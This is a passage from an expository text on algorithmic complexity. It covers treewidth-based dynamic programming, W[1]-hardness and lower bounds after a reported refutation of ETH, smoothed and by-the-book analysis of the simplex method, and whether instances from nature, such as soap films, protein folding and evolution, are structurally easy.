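In Vertex Cover, the parameter is the size of the solution. Treewidth instead describes the structure of the instance by measuring how close its network is to a tree.

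Suppose that five radio transmitters, A, B, C, D and E, stand in a ring around a lake. Neighbours in the ring need different frequencies, and three frequencies are available. A dynamic program can count the valid assignments by looking at three transmitters at a time:

1. Take A, B and C. For each choice of frequencies for A and C, count the options for B. There are two if A and C have the same frequency and one if they differ. The program can now forget B.
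2. Take A, C and D. For each choice for A and D, add up the counts from step 1 over the frequencies that C could have. The sum is 2 if A and D have the same frequency and 3 if they differ.
3. Take A, D and E. A and D can have the same frequency in three ways, which leave two options for E, and different frequencies in six ways, which leave one. The total is 3 × 2 × 2 + 6 × 3 × 1 = 30.

For a ring of 1,000 transmitters, brute force has to check about 10⁴⁷⁷ assignments, while the dynamic program needs 998 steps with 27 combinations each.

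The groups {A, B, C}, {A, C, D} and {A, D, E} are the bags of a tree decomposition, which is a tree whose nodes are sets of points from the network. Every point must be in some bag, any two connected points must share a bag, and the bags that contain a given point must form a connected part of the tree. The last condition allows the program to forget B. The tree in this example is a chain. Where a tree branches, the program combines the tables from the branches.

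The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of a network is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. A tree has treewidth 1, a ring has treewidth 2, and a group of k + 1 people who all know one another has treewidth k.

Marx's tutorial *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction* (2021) presents Eugene Freuder's general version of this algorithm. The algorithm solves constraint satisfaction, the problem of giving each of n variables one of d values so that all constraints hold. If each constraint involves two variables and the network of constraints has treewidth w, it takes about n × d^(w+1) steps. With two values per variable, that is about two million steps per variable at treewidth 20 and two quadrillion at treewidth 50. Exact inference in Bayesian networks works in much the same way, with probabilities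 in place of counts.

### Courcelle's theorem

Bruno Courcelle proved in 1990 that one does not have to invent a new dynamic program for each problem. His theorem covers every property of networks that a formula of monadic second-order logic can express. Such formulas can use "and", "or" and "not", and can refer to all points or connections, to some of them, and to sets of them. For example, three frequencies are enough if there are three sets of transmitters such that every transmitter is in one of them and no two neighbours are in the same one. For each formula φ and treewidth w, an algorithm decides whether a network with n points has the property in

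f(φ, w) × n

steps.

In this general form, the theorem has little practical use because f grows so fast. The proof turns the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves up the tree decomposition. Each switch between "for all" and "there is" in the formula can require a new automaton whose states are sets of the old one's states, so s states can become 2^s. Starting with four states, three switches can lead to 16, then 65,536, then 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits. Markus Frick and Martin Grohe later proved that, unless P = NP, no algorithm for all formulas avoids such towers of exponentials, even on trees. People who use treewidth in practice therefore usually write a dynamic program by hand for their specific problem.

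### Where treewidth is small

Computer programs are the best example of small treewidth in practice. A program's control-flow graph has a point for each block of instructions and a connection wherever execution can pass from one block to another. In 1998 Mikkel Thorup derived a bound of 6 on the treewidth of these graphs for programs without "goto" statements, whatever their length. Jens Gustedt, Ole Mæhle and Jan Arne Telle later measured Java library code and found an average treewidth of at most 2.5. They also showed that Java's labelled "break" and "continue" statements allow arbitrarily large treewidth, so the low average reflects how people write programs as well as the rules of the language.

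Database queries are also simple. Maniu, Senellart and Jog (2019), in *An Experimental Study of the Treewidth of Real-World Graph Data (Extended Version)*, cite an analysis of more than 15 million logged queries in which nearly all had treewidth 1 and only one had treewidth 3. But when they estimated the treewidth of 25 real datasets themselves, drawn from eight domains and ranging from a few thousand to a few million points, they concluded that it is generally too large for treewidth-based algorithms to be efficient.

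Social networks can have high treewidth. Every part of a network of treewidth w contains a point with at most w neighbours within that part. So if a social network contains a group in which everyone has at least 100 friends within the group, the network's treewidth is at least 100. A dynamic program with two values per person would then need a table with about 10³⁰ entries.

Road networks have intermediate treewidth. Roads rarely cross without a junction, and a network of n junctions that can be drawn without crossings has treewidth at most proportional to √n. A square grid of a million junctions has treewidth 1,000. Real road networks have lower treewidth because few roads cross rivers, mountains or the gaps between towns. Whether a treewidth w is small enough depends on the task. To find shortest routes, a program needs only the distances between pairs of junctions in a bag, about w² numbers,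 which is manageable even when 2^w is not.

Many large networks have a dense core surrounded by a tree-like fringe, so Maniu and colleagues also studied partial decompositions, which split up only the fringe and leave the core as one large bag. This can speed up some algorithms, such as shortest-path algorithms, but any difficulty in the core remains.

### Clique and W[1]-hardness

The search tree that helps an agent choose ten appointments to cancel doesn't help it find ten mutual friends among 1,000 people. If two people are not friends, at least one of them is outside the group, so the agent can try excluding each in turn. But it has to exclude 990 people, so the limit on the number of leaves is 2⁹⁹⁰ instead of 2¹⁰. For finding k mutual friends among n people, methods based on matrix multiplication reduce the exponent of n from k to about 0.79k. Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir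 published a faster algorithm in November 2026, but k remains in the exponent.

Rod Downey and Michael Fellows developed a theory of such problems, in which Clique has the role that SAT has for NP. A problem is W[1]-hard if there is a parameterized reduction from Clique to it. Such a reduction may take f(k) times a polynomial number of steps, but the parameter of the new instance must depend only on k. Finding a clique of size k in a network of n people is equivalent to finding a vertex cover of size n − k in the network of strangers, which links exactly the pairs not linked in the original. For n = 1,000, this translation turns k = 10 into k = 990. Because the new parameter depends on n, the translation is not a parameterized reduction.

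The standard assumption is that FPT ≠ W[1], which means that Clique is not fixed-parameter tractable. This assumption implies P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse. It does not exclude an algorithm for Clique that takes n^√k steps. Researchers have used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to exclude such an algorithm.

### Which lower bounds survived

ETH implied the weaker assumption that FPT ≠ W[1], so refuting ETH removed one reason to believe that assumption but did not refute it. A small calculation shows how much is missing. Ten bits can name any one of 1,000 people, so a formula with 100 variables can describe a choice of ten people, with clauses that rule out repeated names and pairs who are not friends. Trying all assignments takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Dividing the exponent by ten would leave 2¹⁰ steps, about as many as there are people. In general, an algorithm that divides the exponent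 by k reduces the work from about n^k to about n.

The new SAT algorithms eventually divide the exponent by any given number, but only for clauses of fixed length. The clauses here have up to 20 literals and get longer as the network grows. Splitting them into clauses of three literals can add millions of variables, which eliminates the saving.

Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses the same calculation to recover many of the old bounds. If a problem can encode the choice of k people with a parameter of size about k log n, a subexponential algorithm for that problem would make Clique fixed-parameter tractable. The table shows how some well-known bounds have changed, where c is a positive constant and t is treewidth.

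| Problem | Time required under ETH | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex Cover with k points | 2^(ck) | False |
| Cluster Editing with k changes | 2^(ck) | False |
| Clique with k points | n^(ck) | Open, even if FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Independent Set | 2^(ct) | Follows from FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Fewest colours for a network | 2^(ct log t) | Follows from FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Constraint satisfaction | n^(ct / log t) | Open, even if FPT ≠ W[1] |

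The first two bounds were refuted along with ETH. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* shows that, for every c above 1, Cluster Editing has an algorithm that takes c^k times a polynomial number of steps. For Vertex Cover, a stronger kernel than Buss's leaves at most 2k points, so an algorithm that is subexponential in the number of points is also subexponential in k when run on the kernel. As with SAT, the new algorithms save time only at impractical sizes.

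The bounds Molter recovers exclude only algorithms for which one can compute how large the parameter must be before a given saving begins. The usual explicit running-time formulas satisfy this condition, so the restriction matters little in practice.

Some lower bounds do not depend on ETH. In Hitting Set, the task is to choose k people so that every committee on a list includes at least one of them. Chen, Chor and colleagues proved in *Tight Lower Bounds for Certain Parameterized NP-Hard Problems* that the exponent of n in its running time must grow in proportion to k unless FPT = W[1]. To get the same bound for Clique, Stefan Szeider has proposed a new assumption about a problem in which people are arranged in k rows of k, and the task is to pick one from each row so that all those picked are friends. Trying every choice takes k^k steps, and he conjectures that no algorithm reduces the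 exponent by more than a constant factor. His conjecture implies FPT ≠ W[1], so it is the riskier assumption. Brunner and colleagues point out that the new Clique algorithm does not affect the conjecture, because the algorithm improves only the constant factor.

### Does efficient inference need small treewidth?

For Bayesian networks, the relevant measure is the treewidth of the moralised graph, which is built by connecting all the variables that directly influence the same variable to each other and then ignoring the directions of the arrows. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag argued in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010) that small treewidth is necessary for any efficient algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks. Their theorem assumes ETH and gives the same bound as the last row of the table, with n as the size of the Bayesian network.

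The proof by Kwisthout and colleagues translates constraint satisfaction into inference. Each original variable becomes a random variable whose values are all equally likely, and each constraint becomes a variable that is true exactly when the constraint holds. Further variables combine these with "and", so the last one has a positive probability of being true exactly when all the constraints can hold together. In their example, four variables each take one of three values, and three of the 81 possible assignments satisfy the constraints, so this probability is 1/27. The proof combines the constraints step by step along a tree decomposition, which raises the treewidth by at most three. Feeding them all into a single "and" could make the treewidth huge, because moralising would connect them all.

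The refutation of ETH removed the support for their bound, but the translation is still valid. Clique can be expressed as constraint satisfaction with k variables, one for each member of the group, whose values are the n people. The structure of the resulting Bayesian network depends only on k. Therefore, if FPT ≠ W[1], no inference algorithm can run in time f(t) times a fixed power of the network's size on all networks, where t is the treewidth. The exponent must then grow with treewidth, but nobody can now derive from ETH how fast.

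This argument applies only when variables can take many values. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) also takes the number of variables as the parameter and proves that inference is complete for a probabilistic class based on W[1]. If every variable has only two values, k variables have 2^k combinations, and the dynamic program is fixed-parameter tractable in treewidth. *New Limits of Treewidth-based tractability in Optimization* (2018) notes that the main theorems on the necessity of small treewidth in constraint satisfaction also assume an unlimited number of values.

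Large treewidth does not make a particular instance hard, either. A 2-SAT formula is easy to solve whatever its treewidth, and the floating-point formulas that have short resolution proofs have large pathwidth.

### Finding the structure

An agent needs a tree decomposition before it can run the dynamic program, and computing treewidth is itself NP-hard. The search tree for Vertex Cover needs no such preparation because it finds the cover as it goes. Hans Bodlaender's algorithm takes time linear in n for any fixed treewidth, but Maniu and colleagues call its constants impractical. In one set of experiments they cite, the largest network for which exact methods finished had 40 points.

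Heuristics are often good enough. A common one removes the points of the network one at a time. Before removing a point, it connects the point's remaining neighbours to one another and puts the point and those neighbours in a bag. In the ring of transmitters, removing B connects A and C, and then removing C connects A and D, which gives the same three bags as before. At each step the heuristic chooses the point with the fewest neighbours, or the one whose removal adds the fewest connections.

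A bad choice makes the bags larger but never makes the answer wrong. With two values per variable, a decomposition of width 12 instead of 10 makes the tables four times as large. These heuristics don't guarantee how close they come to the best width. Tuukka Korhonen's 2021 algorithm finds a decomposition of width at most 2w + 1 in 2^(O(w)) × n steps. At treewidth 20, that bound still allows tables with four trillion entries, compared with two million at the best width.

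Sometimes the instance itself provides the structure. A compiler, for example, can derive a decomposition from a program's nested loops and branches without searching for one. People who build Bayesian networks can also aim for small treewidth, and Kwisthout and colleagues report that engineers usually do this by limiting how many variables directly influence each one. That limit does not guarantee small treewidth. In a 1,000-by-1,000 grid with arrows pointing right and down, at most two variables directly influence each one, but the treewidth is at least 1,000.

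## Smoothed analysis: worst cases under slight noise

Fixed-parameter algorithms are fast only on instances with a suitable structure. Smoothed analysis lets an adversary choose any structure, but assumes that the numbers in the instance are slightly noisy. Spielman and Teng introduced it in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (2001) to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time in the worst case.

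### Linear programming and the simplex method

A linear program asks for the largest value of a linear function subject to linear constraints. Suppose that a workshop earns 3 for each table and 2 for each chair, and can make at most four items a day, of which at most three can be tables. With x tables and y chairs, the task is to maximise

3x + 2y, subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

The points that satisfy the constraints form a polygon with corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4). With more variables, they form a polytope, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. At least one corner is always a best point, so searching the corners is enough.

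George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, starts at one corner and repeatedly moves along an edge to a better corner. Each move is called a pivot step. From (0, 0), where the workshop earns nothing, the method can move to (3, 0), which earns 9, and then to (3, 1), which earns 11. It stops there because the other neighbour of (3, 1) is (0, 4), which earns only 8. When several neighbours are better, as at (0, 0), a pivot rule determines which one the method moves to.

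Bach and Huiberts note in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025) that the number of pivot steps the simplex method takes in practice grows roughly in proportion to the numbers of variables and constraints. According to Roughgarden, the method routinely solves linear programs with millions of both.

### The Klee–Minty cube

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs on which the simplex method is extremely slow. With three variables, one version is to maximise z subject to

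- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
- x/4 ≤ y ≤ 1 − x/4
- y/4 ≤ z ≤ 1 − y/4.

These constraints describe a slightly distorted cube. Bland's rule numbers the constraints and, at each step, moves away from the lowest-numbered one it can leave while increasing z. Starting from (0, 0, 0), it visits all eight corners, and z takes the values 0, 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16, 15/16 and 1. An edge connects the start to the best corner, (0, 0, 1), but the rule takes smaller gains first. Each extra variable doubles the number of corners, so with 50 variables and 100 constraints the rule takes more than a quadrillion steps.

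Another pivot rule might take the direct edge, but researchers have found similar examples for almost every deterministic rule. Linear programming itself can be solved in polynomial time. Leonid Khachiyan proved this in 1979 using the ellipsoid method, though in practice that method is much slower than the simplex method. Interior-point methods, which followed in 1984, also run in polynomial time and are competitive with the simplex method in practice.

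In November 2026 OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the conjecture that a polynomial number of edges is always enough to get from any corner of a polytope to any other. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, this rules out a polynomial worst-case bound for any simplex method that visits only exact corners, whatever its pivot rule. She adds that this has little practical relevance. The smallest polytope in the proof has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, a figure she got from an AI model, and real solvers do not stay on exact corners.

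Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI also released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on the same day. The number of arithmetic operations it needs is polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints, however many digits the data have.

### Between worst case and average case

Let C(x) be the number of steps an algorithm takes on input x. Its worst-case complexity is the maximum of C(x) over all inputs of size n, and its average-case complexity is the expected value of C(x) when x comes from a stated distribution. Smoothed complexity combines the two:

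the maximum, over all x of size n, of the expected value of C(x + σ‖x‖g).

Here g is a list of independent random numbers drawn from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ‖x‖ measures how large the numbers in x are, and σ sets the noise level. The adversary knows the algorithm and chooses x, but cannot foresee the noise. An algorithm's smoothed complexity is polynomial if it is at most a polynomial in n and 1/σ. As σ approaches zero, smoothed complexity approaches worst-case complexity. When σ is so large that the noise is much larger than x, it becomes an average over random inputs.

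Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and an algorithm takes 2⁵⁰ steps on an interval of width 2⁻⁵⁰ and one step everywhere else. Its worst case is 2⁵⁰ steps, and its average over evenly distributed inputs is about two. If the noise has standard deviation 0.01, even an adversary who aims at the slow interval hits it with probability only about 40 × 2⁻⁵⁰, so the expected number of steps is about 41.

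A different algorithm might take 1,000 steps on an interval of width 0.001 and one step elsewhere, which also averages about two. But noise with standard deviation 0.0001 almost never moves an input from the middle of that interval to the outside, so the algorithm's smoothed complexity at that noise level is about 1,000. Smoothed analysis can therefore detect a region of slow inputs even when the average is low, if the region is wide compared with the noise.

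Spielman and Teng considered requiring a bound polynomial in log(1/σ) instead of 1/σ, which would make exponentially small noise sufficient for a polynomial bound. They rejected this as too strong, because for linear programming it would be nearly the same as a polynomial worst-case bound. The known examples that take exponential time under various pivot rules, including Klee and Minty's, also still do so under exponentially small noise.

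### The shadow of a polytope

Spielman and Teng analysed the shadow vertex pivot rule. It starts at a corner that is best for some other objective and gradually turns that objective into the real one. In the workshop, it could start at (0, 4), the corner with the most chairs. Halfway between that objective and 3x + 2y, the corner (3, 1) becomes equally good, and the method moves there. In general, whenever the best corner changes, the new one is a neighbour of the old one.

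All these intermediate objectives lie in one plane. Projecting the polytope onto that plane gives a polygon, its shadow, and every corner the method visits projects to a corner of the shadow. The method therefore takes at most as many pivot steps as the shadow has corners. An ordinary cube has eight corners, and its shadow has at most six, but the shadows of some specially constructed polytopes have exponentially many corners.

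The turns at a polygon's corners add up to 360 degrees, so a polygon with many corners must be nearly flat at most of them. A corner of the polytope is nearly flat only if the constraints that meet there are in a special position, and noise makes this unlikely.

Spielman and Teng made this precise by rotating the objective through the plane. They showed that the probability that the best corner changes within the next small angle ε is at most Kε, where K is polynomial in the number of variables, the number of constraints and 1/σ. A full turn contains 2π/ε slices of angle ε, so the expected number of slices with a change is at most 2πK. When the slices are small enough, each contains at most one change, so the shadow has at most 2πK corners on average.

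That argument holds only if the plane is chosen independently of the noise. A real algorithm is given only the noisy program and must use it to find a starting corner, so its plane depends on the noise. Spielman and Teng therefore treated the noise as the sum of a larger part and a smaller part. The plane is nearly determined once the larger part is added, and the smaller part still provides enough randomness to keep the shadow small.

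### Better bounds

For a program with d variables and n constraints, their complete algorithm takes at most about n⁸⁶d⁵⁵/σ³⁰ pivot steps. This bound is useless at practical sizes. With 100 constraints, n⁸⁶ alone is 10¹⁷², while the polytope has fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ corners, or about 10³⁰. Much of the excess came from turning the bound on the shadow into a bound on the complete algorithm, a step that later work made far more efficient.

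Amit Deshpande and Spielman improved the bound on the shadow itself in 2005, Roman Vershynin in 2009, Daniel Dadush and Huiberts in 2018, and Huiberts, Yin Tat Lee and Xinzhi Zhang in 2023. The table gives the main term of each bound for small σ, ignoring constant factors. The last column shows how much the bound grows when the noise is 100 times smaller.

| Year | Expected corners in the shadow | Growth with 100 times less noise |
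|---|---|---|
| 2001 | d³n / σ⁶ | 10¹² |
| 2005 | dn² log n / σ² | 10,000 |
| 2009 | d³ / σ⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 2018 | d²√(log n) / σ² | 10,000 |
| 2023 | d^3.25 (log n)^1.75 / σ^1.5 | 1,000 |
| 2025 | d^2.75 (log n)^1.75 / σ^0.5 | 10 |

Bach and Huiberts proved the 2025 bound. Their algorithm randomizes one of the two objectives that define the plane, so it no longer relies on noise in the constraints to avoid a badly aligned plane.

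A simplified calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the shadow is about as large as a circle of radius 1, with a perimeter of about 2π. Randomness in the noise and the objective ensures that, for most corners, the preceding corner is worse by at least an amount h proportional to σ. If the edge between them is shorter than ρ, the polygon must turn by an angle of at least h/ρ. At most 2π/ρ edges can be longer than ρ, and at most 2πρ/h corners can turn that sharply. With ρ = √h, these two bounds add up to 4π/√h, or about 12,600 corners when h is one millionth.

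Bach and Huiberts also proved that the dependence on σ is optimal up to logarithmic factors. They used constraints spread evenly around a sphere, which produce a nearly round polytope with tiny faces. Even the shortest path from one side to the other needs about √(d/σ) steps, so no pivot rule can do better. The proof requires about (4/σ)^d constraints, which is 10²⁶ for ten variables and σ = 0.01. It therefore rules out any bound that has a better exponent of σ and grows only with powers of log n, but leaves open whether programs of realistic shape need so many steps.

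It also leaves a large gap between the exponents of d in the upper and lower bounds, which are 2.75 and 0.5. With 100 variables, 200 constraints and σ = 0.0001, the upper bound is about 600 million steps before constant factors, while the growth seen in practice suggests hundreds.

### Knapsack and pseudo-polynomial algorithms

The simplex method solves a problem in P, but noise can also make some NP-hard problems easy. In the knapsack problem, each item has a value and a weight, and the task is to choose the most valuable selection within a weight limit. If the values are whole numbers, a dynamic program can record the smallest weight that achieves each possible total value. Its running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning polynomial in the number of items and the magnitude of the numbers, but not in their number of digits. Hard instances therefore need very large or very precise numbers.

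René Beier and Berthold Vöcking studied problems in which a solution is a set of items, its quality is the sum of the items' values, and the noise affects those values. They proved in 2004 that such a problem has polynomial smoothed complexity exactly when some randomised algorithm solves it in pseudo-polynomial time in the worst case. Polynomial smoothed complexity here means that the running time is polynomial in n, 1/σ and 1/δ on all but a fraction δ of the noisy instances.

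One half of the proof shows that the best selection is usually better than the second best by a clear margin. Suppose there are 100 items with values up to 1, and the noise in each value is spread evenly over a range of width 0.01. For any one item, compare the best selection that includes it with the best that does not. Only the first total includes the item's value, so with the other values fixed, the two totals are within a millionth of each other only if that value falls in an interval two millionths wide. The probability of this is at most 0.02%. The best and second-best selections differ in at least one of the 100 items, so the probability that their totals are within a millionth of each other is at most 2%.

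In the other 98% of cases, an algorithm can round every value down to eight decimal places without changing the winner, because 100 rounding errors add up to less than a millionth. The dynamic program then takes about 10¹² steps, compared with 10³⁰ possible selections. When the margin is smaller, the algorithm keeps more digits.

For the other half, suppose an algorithm is fast on noisy values. It can also solve an instance with whole numbers of moderate size if one first adds noise too small to let a worse selection overtake the best one.

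### Local search for short tours

The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard even when every distance is 1 or 2, so it has no pseudo-polynomial algorithm unless P = NP. Beier and Vöcking's theorem implies that noise in the distances does not make the shortest tour easy to find, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

Noise does help a popular method for finding reasonably short tours. The 2-opt heuristic repeatedly shortens a tour by replacing two of its connections with two others, and stops when no such exchange helps. Matthias Englert, Heiko Röglin and Vöcking constructed sets of towns in the plane for which 2-opt can take exponentially many steps. They also proved a bound for towns whose positions are random with density at most φ, where more noise means a smaller φ. For n towns, the expected number of steps is at most about n^4.33 × φ^2.67, up to logarithmic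 factors.

The worst case requires a long sequence of exchanges that each shorten the tour very little. Noise makes it unlikely that any exchange shortens the tour by only a tiny amount, and the initial tour has limited length, so the exchanges end after polynomially many steps. The final tour may still be longer than the shortest one.

### Exact zeros and noisy data

Spielman and Teng's model adds noise to every number in the constraints, including the zeros, but not to the objective. Bach, Black and colleagues object in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) that fewer than 0.1% of the entries in most practical programs are non-zero. A zero usually means that a variable is unrelated to a constraint, and noise would connect every variable to every constraint. Most entries in the Klee–Minty programs are also zero.

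Spielman and Teng suggested adding noise only to the non-zero entries. But the Klee–Minty construction still works if each 1/4 changes slightly, so Bland's rule still takes exponentially many steps under such noise.

Bach and colleagues also question whether the noise represents measurement or rounding errors. Smoothed analysis gives better guarantees when the noise is larger, yet linear programming software manuals recommend entering data as precisely as possible. In PILOT4, a well-known test problem, independent changes of 0.1% in the untidy-looking coefficients of one constraint make the original solution violate it by 150% on average. Such coefficients are probably related to one another, and independent noise destroys the relation.

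### The simplex method by the book

Their alternative, by-the-book analysis, bases its mathematical assumptions on how people write solvers and prepare linear programs for them. To learn this, Bach and colleagues read textbooks, manuals and source code, and interviewed developers. They found that solvers accept answers that violate a constraint by a small tolerance, typically one millionth. Solvers also often add random noise of about that size to the constraint limits or the objective, mainly to avoid getting stuck. So solvers themselves add some of the noise that smoothed analysis attributes to the data.

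In their model, the solver adds noise to the limits but leaves the coefficients alone, so the zeros survive. With tolerance τ, the expected number of pivot steps is at most about

d^1.5 × ln n × √(M/τ),

times a constant and a slowly growing logarithmic factor. M is the mean width of the set of allowed points, meaning the average distance between two parallel planes that just enclose it, over all directions. The bound holds for any input, but it is useful only if M is moderate. Bach and colleagues therefore measured M on two collections of test programs. In one, most programs had a smaller mean width than a unit cube with the same number of variables. In the other, six programs had mean widths between a million and a billion, perhaps because their units were badly chosen.

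This bound is consistent with the refutation of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, because the solver follows the corners of a slightly altered polytope and returns a slightly inexact answer. Huiberts concludes that perturbing the limits provably speeds up the simplex method.

The model still differs from real solvers in that it uses the shadow vertex rule, which they rarely use, and assumes exact arithmetic. Its bound grows faster with the number of variables than running times do in practice. Taken literally, the bound also suggests that a tolerance 100 times smaller could make a solver ten times slower, but Bach and colleagues know of no reports of such a large effect. Google's solver Glop leaves its random perturbation off by default. The analysis is a better explanation than smoothed analysis in that one can measure its assumptions, but it does not yet explain why the rules that solvers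 actually use are fast.

### Hardness that noise does not remove

Noise helps when bad instances depend on a precise numerical coincidence, such as two selections having almost equal values, but not when the difficulty comes from which combinations are allowed, as in the travelling salesman problem. Noise in the payoffs does not make Nash equilibria easy to find either, under a standard assumption about PPAD.

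Many of an agent's problems have no numbers to perturb. In a planning task, adding or deleting a single precondition can determine whether the goal is reachable, so even the smallest possible change may alter the problem substantially.

One can still define noise for such problems, for example by negating each literal of a 3-SAT formula with probability 1%. But if the adversary picks a random formula, the noise only turns it into another random formula. The smoothed running time is therefore at least as long as the average running time on random formulas. Chvátal and Szemerédi's theorem implies that this average is exponential for solvers based on resolution when the ratio of clauses to variables is fixed and high.

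Noise of this kind does make some problems on networks easier. Suppose an adversary designs a network that can be coloured with k colours, and noise then adds or removes connections at random but leaves the network still colourable that way. Avrim Blum and Joel Spencer found a polynomial-time algorithm that finds such a colouring if there is enough noise. Spielman and Teng mention similar results by Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian, who also showed that significantly better results would contradict standard assumptions in complexity theory.

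## Are problems from nature and society easy because they are structured?

Random noise may make worst cases rare in practice. Another common argument is that physics, evolution and human institutions produce the instances agents meet, and leave patterns that make them easy. Some people think that nature cannot solve hard problems either, so any problem it solves quickly must be easy. Others think that simple processes generate learnable data, or that an instance worth solving has a clear answer. A sceptic can reply that people mostly attempt problems they expect to solve.

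### Soap films

A Steiner tree is the shortest network of line segments that connects a given set of points, where segments may also meet at extra junctions. Finding one is NP-hard. According to computer science folklore, if you put pegs between two glass plates and dip them in soapy water, the film that forms will connect the pegs by the shortest tree. In *P=NP*, Bringsjord and Taylor concluded that P equals NP, because an ordinary computer can simulate a soap film efficiently. Someone who believes P differs from NP can reverse the reasoning and conclude that the film solves only easy instances.

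Both conclusions assume that the film finds the shortest tree. Aaronson tested this in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, using two glass plates and copper rods, on instances of three to seven pegs. With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the shortest tree, but it failed more often with more pegs. Dipping the same pegs again could produce a different tree, and some films did not connect all the pegs.

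A film contracts until no small movement would shorten it, so it can stop before reaching the shortest tree. Suppose four pegs stand at the corners of a rectangle 10 cm high and 12 cm wide. The shortest tree has two junctions joined by a horizontal segment and is 29.3 cm long. A tree with a vertical segment between the junctions is 30.8 cm long, but any small movement of its junctions makes it longer. To change into the shorter tree, it would first have to stretch to 31.2 cm, where the two junctions merge.

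Spin glasses, which are magnets with conflicting forces between their atoms, can get stuck in the same way. So when a physical system settles quickly, that is evidence of an easy instance only if someone has checked that the system reached the optimum.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, often within milliseconds. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) cites an estimate that a typical protein has about 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes. The contrast between this number and the speed of folding is known as Levinthal's paradox. But a large number of possibilities does not make a problem hard. A computer can sort 167 names almost instantly, although there are more than 10³⁰⁰ ways to order them.

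Better evidence of hardness comes from simplified models. In the HP model, each amino acid is either water-repelling (H) or not (P), and the chain lies on a grid without occupying any point twice. The best fold has the most pairs of H's that are neighbours on the grid but not along the chain. The chain HPPH has no such pair when straight and one when bent into a square. Finding the best fold of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard on both square and cubic grids. Bahi, Bienia and colleagues (2013) object in *Is protein folding problem really a NP-complete one?* that the proof allows folds that are impossible in practice, so it may not apply to real proteins.

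Natural proteins can be easy instances of the folding problem even if the general problem is hard. *Computational complexity of the landscape I* notes that random amino acid sequences generally do not settle into a unique shape, and attributes the reliability of natural proteins to billions of years of selection. *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* also concludes that only a small fraction of sequences fold reliably. Aaronson points out that a protein with unpredictable folds would usually harm the organism that depends on it, although prions show that misfolding still happens. If someone built an artificial protein to encode a hard 3-SAT formula, there would be no particular reason for it to fold quickly.

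DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 known protein structures, and the program reached atomic accuracy in a 2020 competition. This is strong evidence that moderate computing power is enough to predict the shapes of natural proteins. It doesn't show that random sequences or the HP model are easy, because AlphaFold was trained on proteins that evolution had selected.

### Evolution on hard landscapes

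Evolution can be viewed as a search. In a simple model, each of n genes has two variants, and every combination of variants has a fitness. A population changes one gene at a time, each time moving to a fitter combination, and stops at a local peak, where no single change increases fitness. Biologists have traditionally assumed that populations reach these peaks quickly unless other evolutionary forces interfere.

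In *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution*, Kaznatcheev proved that evolution can fail to reach a fitness peak quickly on some landscapes. In one kind of landscape, there is a single peak that can be reached from anywhere in at most n fitness-increasing mutations, where n is the number of genetic sites that can mutate. Yet a population that picks at random among the fitter mutations can need more than polynomially many steps in n. The Klee–Minty cube also has a single peak, which climbers can reach by a short route or an exponentially long one. Under a standard assumption about the complexity of local search, there are also landscapes with many peaks where no evolutionary process can quickly find even a local peak.

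The difficulty remains even if few genes interact. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) constructed landscapes from a chain of groups of eight variables. From a certain starting point, every uphill route is exponentially long. But because the pathwidth is low, a dynamic program can find the highest peak efficiently. Structure that makes an instance easy for a computer therefore may not help the process that occurs in nature.

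Other structures do help local search. If the interactions among n genes form a tree, every uphill route takes at most n(n + 1)/2 steps, or 5,050 for 100 genes. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) identifies a larger class of single-peaked landscapes that an efficient test can recognise. Many local search methods are fast on this class, including one that takes random uphill steps, but always taking the steepest step can still require exponential time.

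An organism may still be far from a fitness peak, so its existence does not show that evolution faced an easy instance. In long-term experiments with bacteria, fitness has kept rising for tens of thousands of generations. Kaznatcheev notes that the size of the gains follows a pattern his theory predicts for hard landscapes. This does not confirm the theory, since its theorems show only that hard landscapes exist, not that they are common in nature.

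Some cognitive scientists suggest that evolution lets brains avoid hard problems by giving them shortcuts suited to their surroundings. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* shows that finding suitable shortcuts is itself intractable in the worst case. Evolution could still find good shortcuts in favourable environments, but then the explanation depends on the environment being favourable.

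### Simple processes and learnable data

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) ask how neural networks of modest size can be useful when there are so many possible functions. Describing an arbitrary yes-or-no function of n yes-or-no inputs takes 2ⁿ bits, which is more than the number of atoms in the universe when n is above 260. They argue that physics produces only a tiny and unusually simple fraction of all functions.

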